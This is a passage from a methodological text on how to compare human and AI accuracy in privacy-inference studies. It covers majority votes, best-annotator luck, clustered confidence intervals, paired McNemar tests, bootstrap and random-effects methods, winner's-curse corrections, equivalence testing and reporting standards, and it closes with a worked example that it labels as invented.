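The bias would help Gemini wherever strangers are common. The next table uses the hit and false-alarm rates from the video test and changes only the share of familiar pairs.

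| Share of familiar pairs | Majority vote, accuracy | Gemini, accuracy | Always "stranger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 67% | 50% |
| 25% | 73% | 79% | 75% |
| 10% | 74% | 87% | 90% |

People are more accurate than Gemini if more than about 38% of pairs are familiar, and less accurate below that. When only 10% are familiar, always answering "stranger" is more accurate than either, though it would never find a familiar pair. An intruder looking for a target's friends would care more about the "familiar" answers. At that base rate, 36% of the pairs Gemini called familiar would be familiar, compared with 23% for the majority vote, but Gemini would miss more of the real friends. People who knew that few pairs were familiar might also answer "familiar" less often, which would change their rates.

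### One person, a crowd or the best person

Four summaries of the same people's ability give very different results on the FriendBench videos.

| Human summary | People | Compared with the best model (66.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 60.9% | Model ahead by 5.8 points |
| Majority vote | 71.9% | People ahead by 5.2 points |
| Best annotators | About 75% | People ahead by about 8 points |
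| At least one of two annotators right | About 85% | People ahead by about 18 points |

(The last human figure is a calculation that assumes two average annotators make mistakes independently, so 1 − 0.391² = 0.847.)

The best model was picked from five. The other four scored between 53.1% and 58.3%, and all five averaged 57.9%, three points below the average annotator. The average annotator therefore scored higher than the models' average but lower than the best model.

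#### Why a crowd does better, and why it stops improving

A majority vote helps when people are right more often than not and make different mistakes. If three people are each right 60.9% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 66% of the time. With 25 such people, it is right about 87% of the time.

The real majority, with at least 25 annotators per pair, reached only 71.9%, because people often make the same mistakes. Suppose 70% of people are right about each of 70 pairs, but only 40% are right about each of another 30. The average person is right 61% of the time. A majority vote of 25 people gets about 98% of the first group right but only 15% of the second, or 73% overall. Adding more people would push the score towards 70%, since a larger crowd is almost certain to be right about the first group and wrong about the second.

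Some of the FriendBench pairs misled most annotators, and a few did so in all three media. Girard and colleagues estimated that pairs varied in difficulty six to seven times as much as annotators varied in skill. Shared stereotypes could also mislead most people about income or occupation. If most people wrongly think an untidy flat belongs to a student, asking more people won't correct the mistake.

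Readers can also mistake a crowd's score for one person's ability. In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people with neutral expressions, no make-up or jewellery, and their hair pulled back. Human raters and a facial recognition algorithm then judged their politics from the photos. According to the abstract, these judgments correlated with the true scores at 0.21 for people and 0.22 for the algorithm, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

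| Human ratings averaged per face | Faces with enough ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 549 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 375 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 145 | 0.21 |
| 13 | 59 | 0.02 |

The published human figure, a correlation of 0.21, uses the average of 11 ratings per face and covers about a quarter of the faces. A single rating was no better than guessing, so these results don't show that a typical person can judge politics from a face about as well as the algorithm. The 0.21 was the highest of 15 correlations, one for each number of ratings from 1 to 15, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.36. Kosinski and colleagues attribute the lower correlations for more than 11 ratings to the small number of faces with that many ratings. This is plausible, but having few faces may also have inflated the correlation at 11.

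The annotators also showed a response bias. They tended to agree with every statement about a person or disagree with all of them, so their ratings of whether someone voted for liberals and whether the same person voted for conservatives had a correlation of 0.05, compared with −0.92 in the photographed people's own answers. Kosinski and colleagues suspect that the annotators were inattentive and found the task too hard.

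#### Why the best annotator is partly lucky

The highest score in a group partly reflects good luck. Each FriendBench annotator judged only 32 pairs in one medium. If all 92 video annotators had the same 60.9% chance of judging any pair correctly, about six would score 75% or more. The best annotators scored about 75%, and only one beat the majority vote, so the top scores are no evidence of unusual skill.

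If that annotator judged another 32 pairs, they would most likely score close to the average. Researchers who want to know what a gifted person can do should pick the best annotators on one set of items and score them on another. Both sets need to be large, because an average annotator's score has a standard error of almost nine points on 32 items but less than three on 300.

#### What "either of two" means

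Counting an item as solved if either of two people gets it right always favours people over a model with one attempt. Under this rule, even two people tossing coins would solve 75% of two-option items. A real pair would have to choose between their answers when they disagreed, and without the answer key they might choose wrongly. Taking the better of two finalists' guesses, as in the GeoGuesser Bench comparison, gives people the same advantage. A fair comparison would use the better of two models' answers, or of two attempts by one model.

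This summary can show that an item contains usable evidence, because at least one person found the answer, but only if a lucky guess is unlikely. If 25 people guess between two options, at least one is almost certain to be right by chance. But if 25 people try to name a town and one succeeds, the photo probably contained some evidence of the location.

### The ImageNet baseline

The best-known human baseline in image recognition is an error rate of 5.1%. It comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), a report on a yearly competition in which software sorted photos into 1,000 categories. People and software could name up to five categories per photo, and an answer was wrong if none of the five matched the label.

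The 5.1% figure comes from one person. The task is very hard without practice, partly because people don't know which categories exist, so Russakovsky and colleagues used two annotators who had trained for it and compared both with GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner.

| Annotator | Practice photos | Test photos | Annotator's error | GoogLeNet's error on those photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
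| A2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

If A2 had been the only annotator, the competition report would have shown software well ahead of people. Nearly half of A2's errors happened because A2 overlooked the right category in the list. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that people need a lot of training to compete on this task, and that a trained person could still beat GoogLeNet (*p* = 0.022). But that *p*-value accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of photos. With 1,500 photos, A1's error rate is accurate to within about 1.1 points, but we can't tell from it how much other trained people would differ.

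The two annotators had 204 photos in common, on which several human summaries can be set against the same GoogLeNet result.

| On the same 204 photos | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A1 and A2 | 17.5 | 8.6% |
| A1, the better annotator | 11 | 5.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 10 | 4.9% |
| Neither A1 nor A2 right | 5 | 2.5% |

GoogLeNet clearly beat the pair's average and beat A1 by one photo, but it made twice as many errors as the pair would have if a photo counted as correct whenever either of them was right. On the larger set of 1,500 photos, A1 did better than GoogLeNet. Whether people outperformed the model on ImageNet therefore depends on how the human scores are summarized and which photos are used.

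Models have since overtaken even trained people on average. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared two newer models with the best human labeller from an earlier study on 1,000 photos, counting any valid label as correct. The better model was right on 98.6% of the photos and the person on 97.4%. The model's lead came from animals and other organisms, where it scored 98.4% and the person 95.4%. The person was slightly ahead on objects, with 99.0% against 98.8%. Privacy studies that average over many traits can hide similar differences, so they should publish the score for each trait.

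### Choosing a summary for a privacy question

| Privacy question | Human score | Matching model score |
|---|---|---|
| What can a typical stranger infer? | Average annotator, with the spread between people | Average over several ordinary prompts |
| What can an online group infer by pooling its guesses? | Majority vote, with the number of voters | Majority vote of several models or attempts |
| What can a client buy from an investigator? | Average of several trained investigators | A model with a carefully refined prompt |
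| Does the photo contain evidence that anyone can use? | Share of items that at least one person solved, on questions where lucky guesses are rare | Share that at least one of the same number of model attempts solved |
| Who is better at telling two groups apart? | *d*′ or balanced accuracy | The same measure |
| How often is someone wrongly said to have a trait? | Share of positive answers that are wrong, at the real base rate | The same measure |

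For most people who post a photo, the relevant viewer is one stranger, so the average annotator is the natural baseline. A majority vote suits a photo that hundreds of people examine on a forum, although a forum can do better than a vote because a member who recognises a shop sign can explain it to the others, instead of just casting one vote among many.

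## Testing the gap and reporting it

A different set of owners, annotators or model runs might have changed the gap between people and the model, or even reversed it. A confidence interval shows how large the true gap could plausibly be, but only if it accounts for every such source of variation.

### Four sources of variation

Items differ in how much evidence they contain, and two videos from the same owner tend to be similarly easy or hard. Annotators differ in skill. Most models' output is partly random, so a second run on the same item can give a different answer.

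Suppose a study has 100 videos, two from each of 50 owners, and 60 annotators each judge ten of them. Six annotators judge each video, and 60% of the 600 judgements are correct. If all 600 were independent, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 600), or 3.9 percentage points.

The 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in this formula is the variance of a single judgement. Suppose this variance comes from the sources below. Each source's share of the variance of the average is its own variance divided by the number of owners, videos, annotators or judgements, whichever applies.

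| Source | Variance | Number in the study | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0.068 | 50 | 0.00136 |
| Videos from the same owner | 0.040 | 100 | 0.00040 |
| Annotators | 0.012 | 60 | 0.00020 |
| Chance in single judgements | 0.120 | 600 | 0.00020 |
| Total | 0.240 | | 0.00216 |

The margin of error is then 1.96 × √0.00216, or 9.1 percentage points, more than twice the first figure. The 600 judgements give only as much precision as about 111 independent ones (0.24 / 0.00216).

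FriendBench's video test shows a similar effect in real data. The average annotator scored 60.9%, and treating the 2,944 judgements as independent gives a margin of error of 1.8 points. Girard and colleagues allowed for differences between pairs and between annotators, which gave a margin of 4.0 points (56.9% to 64.9%).

The same mistake is common when researchers test models alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated standard errors for three tests with related questions. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this grouping. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

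Researchers can reduce the variation between model runs by averaging the model's scores over several runs on each item. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

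Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, is not a substitute for extra runs. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer to a yes/no question, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes zero. This removes the variation between runs, but in Miller's example it triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

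### A paired test on 100 items

Suppose a model and a crowd of annotators judge the same 100 photos, each from a different owner. The model gets 70 right and the crowd's majority vote gets 60. If the scores came from two separate sets of photos, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 6.7 points. The 95% interval for the model's 10-point lead would then run from −3.1 to 23.1 points (*p* = 0.14).

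This calculation ignores the fact that the photos were the same. A paired comparison uses the result on each photo.

| | Crowd right | Crowd wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 70 photos that the model and the crowd both got right or both got wrong don't show which is better. Of the other 30, only the model was right on 20 and only the crowd was right on 10. If the two were equally good, each of these 30 photos would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 in either direction would happen about 10% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Girard and colleagues used in FriendBench.

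The paired standard error is 5.4 points, and the interval narrows to between −0.6 and 20.6 points. Pairing helps because the model and the crowd tend to be right on the same photos. The gap is still not significant at the usual 5% level, but with 200 photos and the same proportions, *p* would be about 0.01.

The result also depends on how many photos both the model and the crowd got right. If the model alone had been right on 12 photos and the crowd alone on two, the scores would still be 70% and 60%, but *p* would be 0.013. Researchers should therefore publish the paired table, or better still every answer, so that others can repeat the test.

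Averaging over repeated model runs makes paired comparisons more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, when two models are compared on 164 programming problems, pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 points, while pairing and averaging over many runs reduces it to between 1 and 2. People remember a photo they have already judged, so researchers need several annotators per item instead of repeated answers from one person.

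The McNemar test assumes that the items are independent, so its *p*-value would be too small if the 100 photos came from 20 owners. The test also treats the crowd as fixed, so the *p*-value accounts for chance variation in the choice of photos but not in the choice of annotators.

### Resampling owners and annotators

A bootstrap can allow for both owners and annotators. It uses the data to imitate what would happen if researchers repeated the study many times with new people. For a study with 50 owners and 60 annotators, the steps are:

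1. Draw 50 owners at random from the 50 in the study, putting each back before the next draw. Some owners come up two or three times and others not at all. Keep all of an owner's items together.
2. Draw 60 annotators in the same way.
3. Count each judgement as often as its owner and its annotator came up. If the owner came up twice and the annotator three times, the judgement counts six times.
4. Calculate the human accuracy from these judgements and the model's accuracy on the same draw of owners. If the model had several runs, draw from those too. Record the gap.
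5. Repeat the whole procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

A common mistake is to resample individual judgements instead of owners and annotators, which makes the interval too narrow because it treats the judgements as independent. Resampling only owners or only annotators leaves out one source of variation. Kang and colleagues resampled owners and annotators separately in their HumanVQA experiment. For people's accuracy in guided search (81.0%), both intervals have a margin of about 1.5 points. Accounting for both sources at once would widen the margin to roughly 2 points.

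The bootstrap can't make up for a very small sample. In the study of composite voices, 50 listeners judged only three speakers. Resampling three speakers with replacement can produce only ten different combinations of the same three voices.

### A model with random effects

Researchers can also estimate how much owners and annotators vary and include that variation in a regression. If *p* is the chance that an answer is correct, a suitable equation is:

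log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bM* + *u* + *sM* + *v*(1 − *M*)

*M* is 1 if the model gave the answer and 0 if a person did. The terms are:

- *a*, how well a typical annotator does on a typical owner
- *b*, the model's average lead
- *u*, how easy this owner is
- *s*, how much larger or smaller the model's lead is for this owner than on average
- *v*, how skilled this annotator is.

The last three terms are random effects. The regression assumes that *u* follows a bell curve across owners and estimates the curve's width, rather than reporting each owner's ease separately. It does the same for *s* and *v*. If owners contribute several items each, the equation needs another term for the item.

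It is easy to forget *s*, but without it the regression assumes that the model's lead is the same for every owner. If the model does much better on some owners and worse on others, the interval for its average lead will be too narrow.

Girard and colleagues fitted a simpler model of this kind to the human answers in FriendBench and found more variation between pairs than between annotators. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was between 0.67 and 0.95 for pairs and between 0.10 and 0.14 for annotators. An annotator with a 60% chance of judging an average pair correctly would have a 77% chance on a pair that is easier by 0.8. An annotator who is better by 0.12 would have a 63% chance on the average pair.

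The two methods often agree. Kang and colleagues fitted regressions with and without random effects for participants and items, and the estimates for the viewing conditions differed by no more than 0.1 points. Random effects suit designs in which each annotator judges only some of the items, but the method assumes that the effects follow bell curves. The bootstrap doesn't assume this, but it needs a reasonable number of owners and annotators.

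### Methods from medical imaging

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. To find out whether a new kind of scan is better than an old one, they ask several radiologists (the readers) to judge scans of the same patients (the cases). A multi-reader, multi-case analysis then tests whether the difference would hold for other readers and cases. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design for evaluating products before they go on sale. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical study as having 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it.

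*Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, shows how one standard method works. The researchers calculated each reader's score under each imaging condition, then recalculated the scores 56 times, leaving out a different one of the 56 cases each time. If the scores change a lot depending on which case is missing, they would probably also change with a new set of cases. The method combines this uncertainty with the differences between readers. Each case included several teeth, which the researchers left out together. A privacy study should likewise leave out all of an owner's photos together.

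In a privacy study, annotators take the place of readers and owners take the place of cases. If the claim is about one model rather than a population of models, researchers can treat the model as fixed and let only the annotators and owners vary.

The medical literature also has tools for planning a study's size. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) presents software that calculates how large a study has to be to detect a given difference. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* quotes Hillis and Schartz's advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more, so that the results hold for other readers and cases. Four is a low minimum for a privacy study because members of the public have no common training.

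### The best of many models

All these methods assume that researchers chose the model before seeing its score. If they test many models and report the best, that model's score is too high on average because it is partly due to luck, as the best annotator's score is. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that standard confidence intervals are then invalid too.

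Suppose 13 models all have a true accuracy of 50%. The everyday-video study tested that many combinations of model and input. On 100 items, each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best of the 13 would average about 58%. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5 because the models answered the same items, the best would average about 56%. People with a true accuracy of 50% would therefore seem to be 6 to 8 points behind the best model. Choosing the best-scoring model separately for each trait repeats this error on every trait.

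Ranking models by their accuracy on the items they answered makes the inflation worse. In the everyday-video study, the best score on marital status would be based on only about 53 answers even if the model was tested on all 508 videos. Scores based on so few answers vary more by chance, so they are more likely to be at the top or bottom of the table.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the inflation on 14 tests of language models. They split each test's tasks in half at random, found the best model on one half and scored it again on the other. Across 200 splits per test, the winner's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points. Their estimates of the inflation on the complete tests ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest, 3.07 and 3.86 points, came from tests with only 50 tasks.

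The simplest remedy is to choose the model, prompt and input on a separate selection set, then test only the best combination on the remaining owners. The owners set aside for refining prompts can also serve as the selection set. The drawback is a smaller test.

If there are too few owners to split, researchers can estimate the inflation and subtract it. Xu and colleagues draw random sets of tasks smaller than the full test, such as 268 out of 500. For each set, they find the winner and calculate how much higher it scores there than on the full test. They average this excess over thousands of sets and multiply it by the square root of 268/500, because scores on the full test are less noisy. In their split tests, this correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. They warn that it can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. A privacy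 study should draw random sets of owners instead of single items.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

In the paired example, *p* was 0.10 and the interval ran from −0.6 to 20.6 points. That interval is consistent with no difference, but also with a model that is 20 points better, so the result doesn't show that the model and the crowd are equally good. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* acknowledges the same limit. It had only 29 negative cases, so the interval for one expert's accuracy on them ran from 47.3% to 80.1%, and the researchers note that such figures do not rule out small differences.

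To show equivalence, researchers first decide how large a gap would still be unimportant. If they choose 5 points, they have to rule out a lead of more than 5 points for either the model or people. They can do this with two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5.

Showing equivalence within 5 points takes many items. Suppose the model and the crowd disagree on 30% of items and each wins half of those, so their scores are identical. With 100 items, the 90% interval for the difference in scores runs from −9 to 9 points. Even with tied scores, a study needs 325 items to bring that interval within 5 points of zero. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the two really are equal, it needs about 1,030. FriendBench, with 96 pairs, could not have shown that the best model and the crowd were equivalent by this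 standard.

Similar scores are not enough to show that a model is equivalent to people. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaced some human labels with a language model's and tested whether agreement among the labels stayed equivalent. The model passed this test on film ratings and failed it on political fact-checks, although its labels barely changed the agreement in either case.

When only one direction matters, a non-inferiority test can show that one side is not worse than the other by more than the margin. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) set the margin at two percentage points when comparing how well people and language models work out whether "they" refers to one person or several. The result can also depend on which people are in the comparison. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, eight commercial AI systems were less accurate overall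 than 204 radiologists, but non-inferior to the least experienced radiologists on mammograms.

To show that its model can infer no more from a photo than a person could, a company has to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the model's lead is below the margin. A non-significant lead in a small study doesn't show this, and accepting it as proof would reward companies for testing too few items.

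### What published baselines leave out

Readers can check these calculations only if the report describes the human test. Kang and colleagues audited the reports behind 101 sets of visual questions in a widely used testing toolkit. They used a language model to find the relevant passages, and a researcher checked every entry.

Fifty-two of the reports had no human baseline. Of the other 49, only one stated a time limit for its annotators, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that these are gaps in documentation. Readers can't tell from the reports whether the human tests were careful.

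The gaps also make published scores hard to reproduce. Three of the ten sets in the HumanVQA experiment had a single published figure for human accuracy. In guided search, Kang and colleagues' participants came within two points of one of these figures and fell 13 points short of another. The third figure is for V\*, where the gap was 38 points. The comparisons are approximate because the published figures cover each full set in its original answer format.

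*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, has five items on human baselines. Developers can meet each in part or in full.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
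| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, time spent on a typical question, and any problems |
| No baseline: reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| No baseline: alternative | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why the alternative is useful, and its main uncertainties |

The information has to be in the model's own report, even if another organisation ran the human test. Most of this applies to privacy studies without changes. But the items on human baselines don't cover how often people answered "unknown" or how many owners the media came from, and either can determine whether the people or the model score higher.

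In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote the standard, checked three developers' reports against it. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven.

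All three reports included a version of the same virology test. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human score, and the other two gave a human score but no labelled intervals, so no report had everything needed to judge the gap. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Gemini's results on six tests. Gemini was ahead on three, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The virology comparison was still uneven, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test, in which they had to find all the correct answers instead of one.

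### A filled-in example

The tables below show what a privacy study could report for one trait, the region where the owner lives. All the figures are invented. The first table describes the test.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 adults from a national panel, with quotas for age and education; 4 others excluded for failing attention checks | One model and prompt, chosen on 40 other owners |
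| Items | 100 photos from 100 owners; 10 photos per annotator, 7 annotators per photo | The same 100 photos |
| Answer key | Owners' own reports of where they lived when they took the photo | The same |
| Question | Five regions or "unknown", shown before the photo | The same |
| Conditions | Full resolution with zoom; no time limit, web search or AI; bonus for correct answers, deduction for wrong ones | Full resolution with enlarged crops; no web search; same scoring rule in the prompt |
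| Repetition | One answer per annotator and photo | Five runs, with 68% to 71% of all items correct; results below are from the first |
| Median time per item | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 9 seconds |

The second table gives the results. Random guessing would score 20%, and always naming the most common region would score 31%.

| | Average annotator | Majority vote of seven | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
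| Coverage | 90% | 100% | 84% |
| Accuracy on answered items | 55.6% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy on all items | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 95% interval, all items | 43% to 57% | 50% to 70% | 61% to 79% |
| Model's lead, all items | 20 points | 10 points | |
| 95% interval for the lead | 10 to 30 points | −1 to 21 points | |

The first interval for the lead comes from resampling owners and annotators, and the second from the paired comparison of the same photos. The researchers could conclude from these results that the model is better than a typical adult at inferring the region from such photos. They could not conclude that it is better than the majority vote of seven adults, or that the two are equally good.
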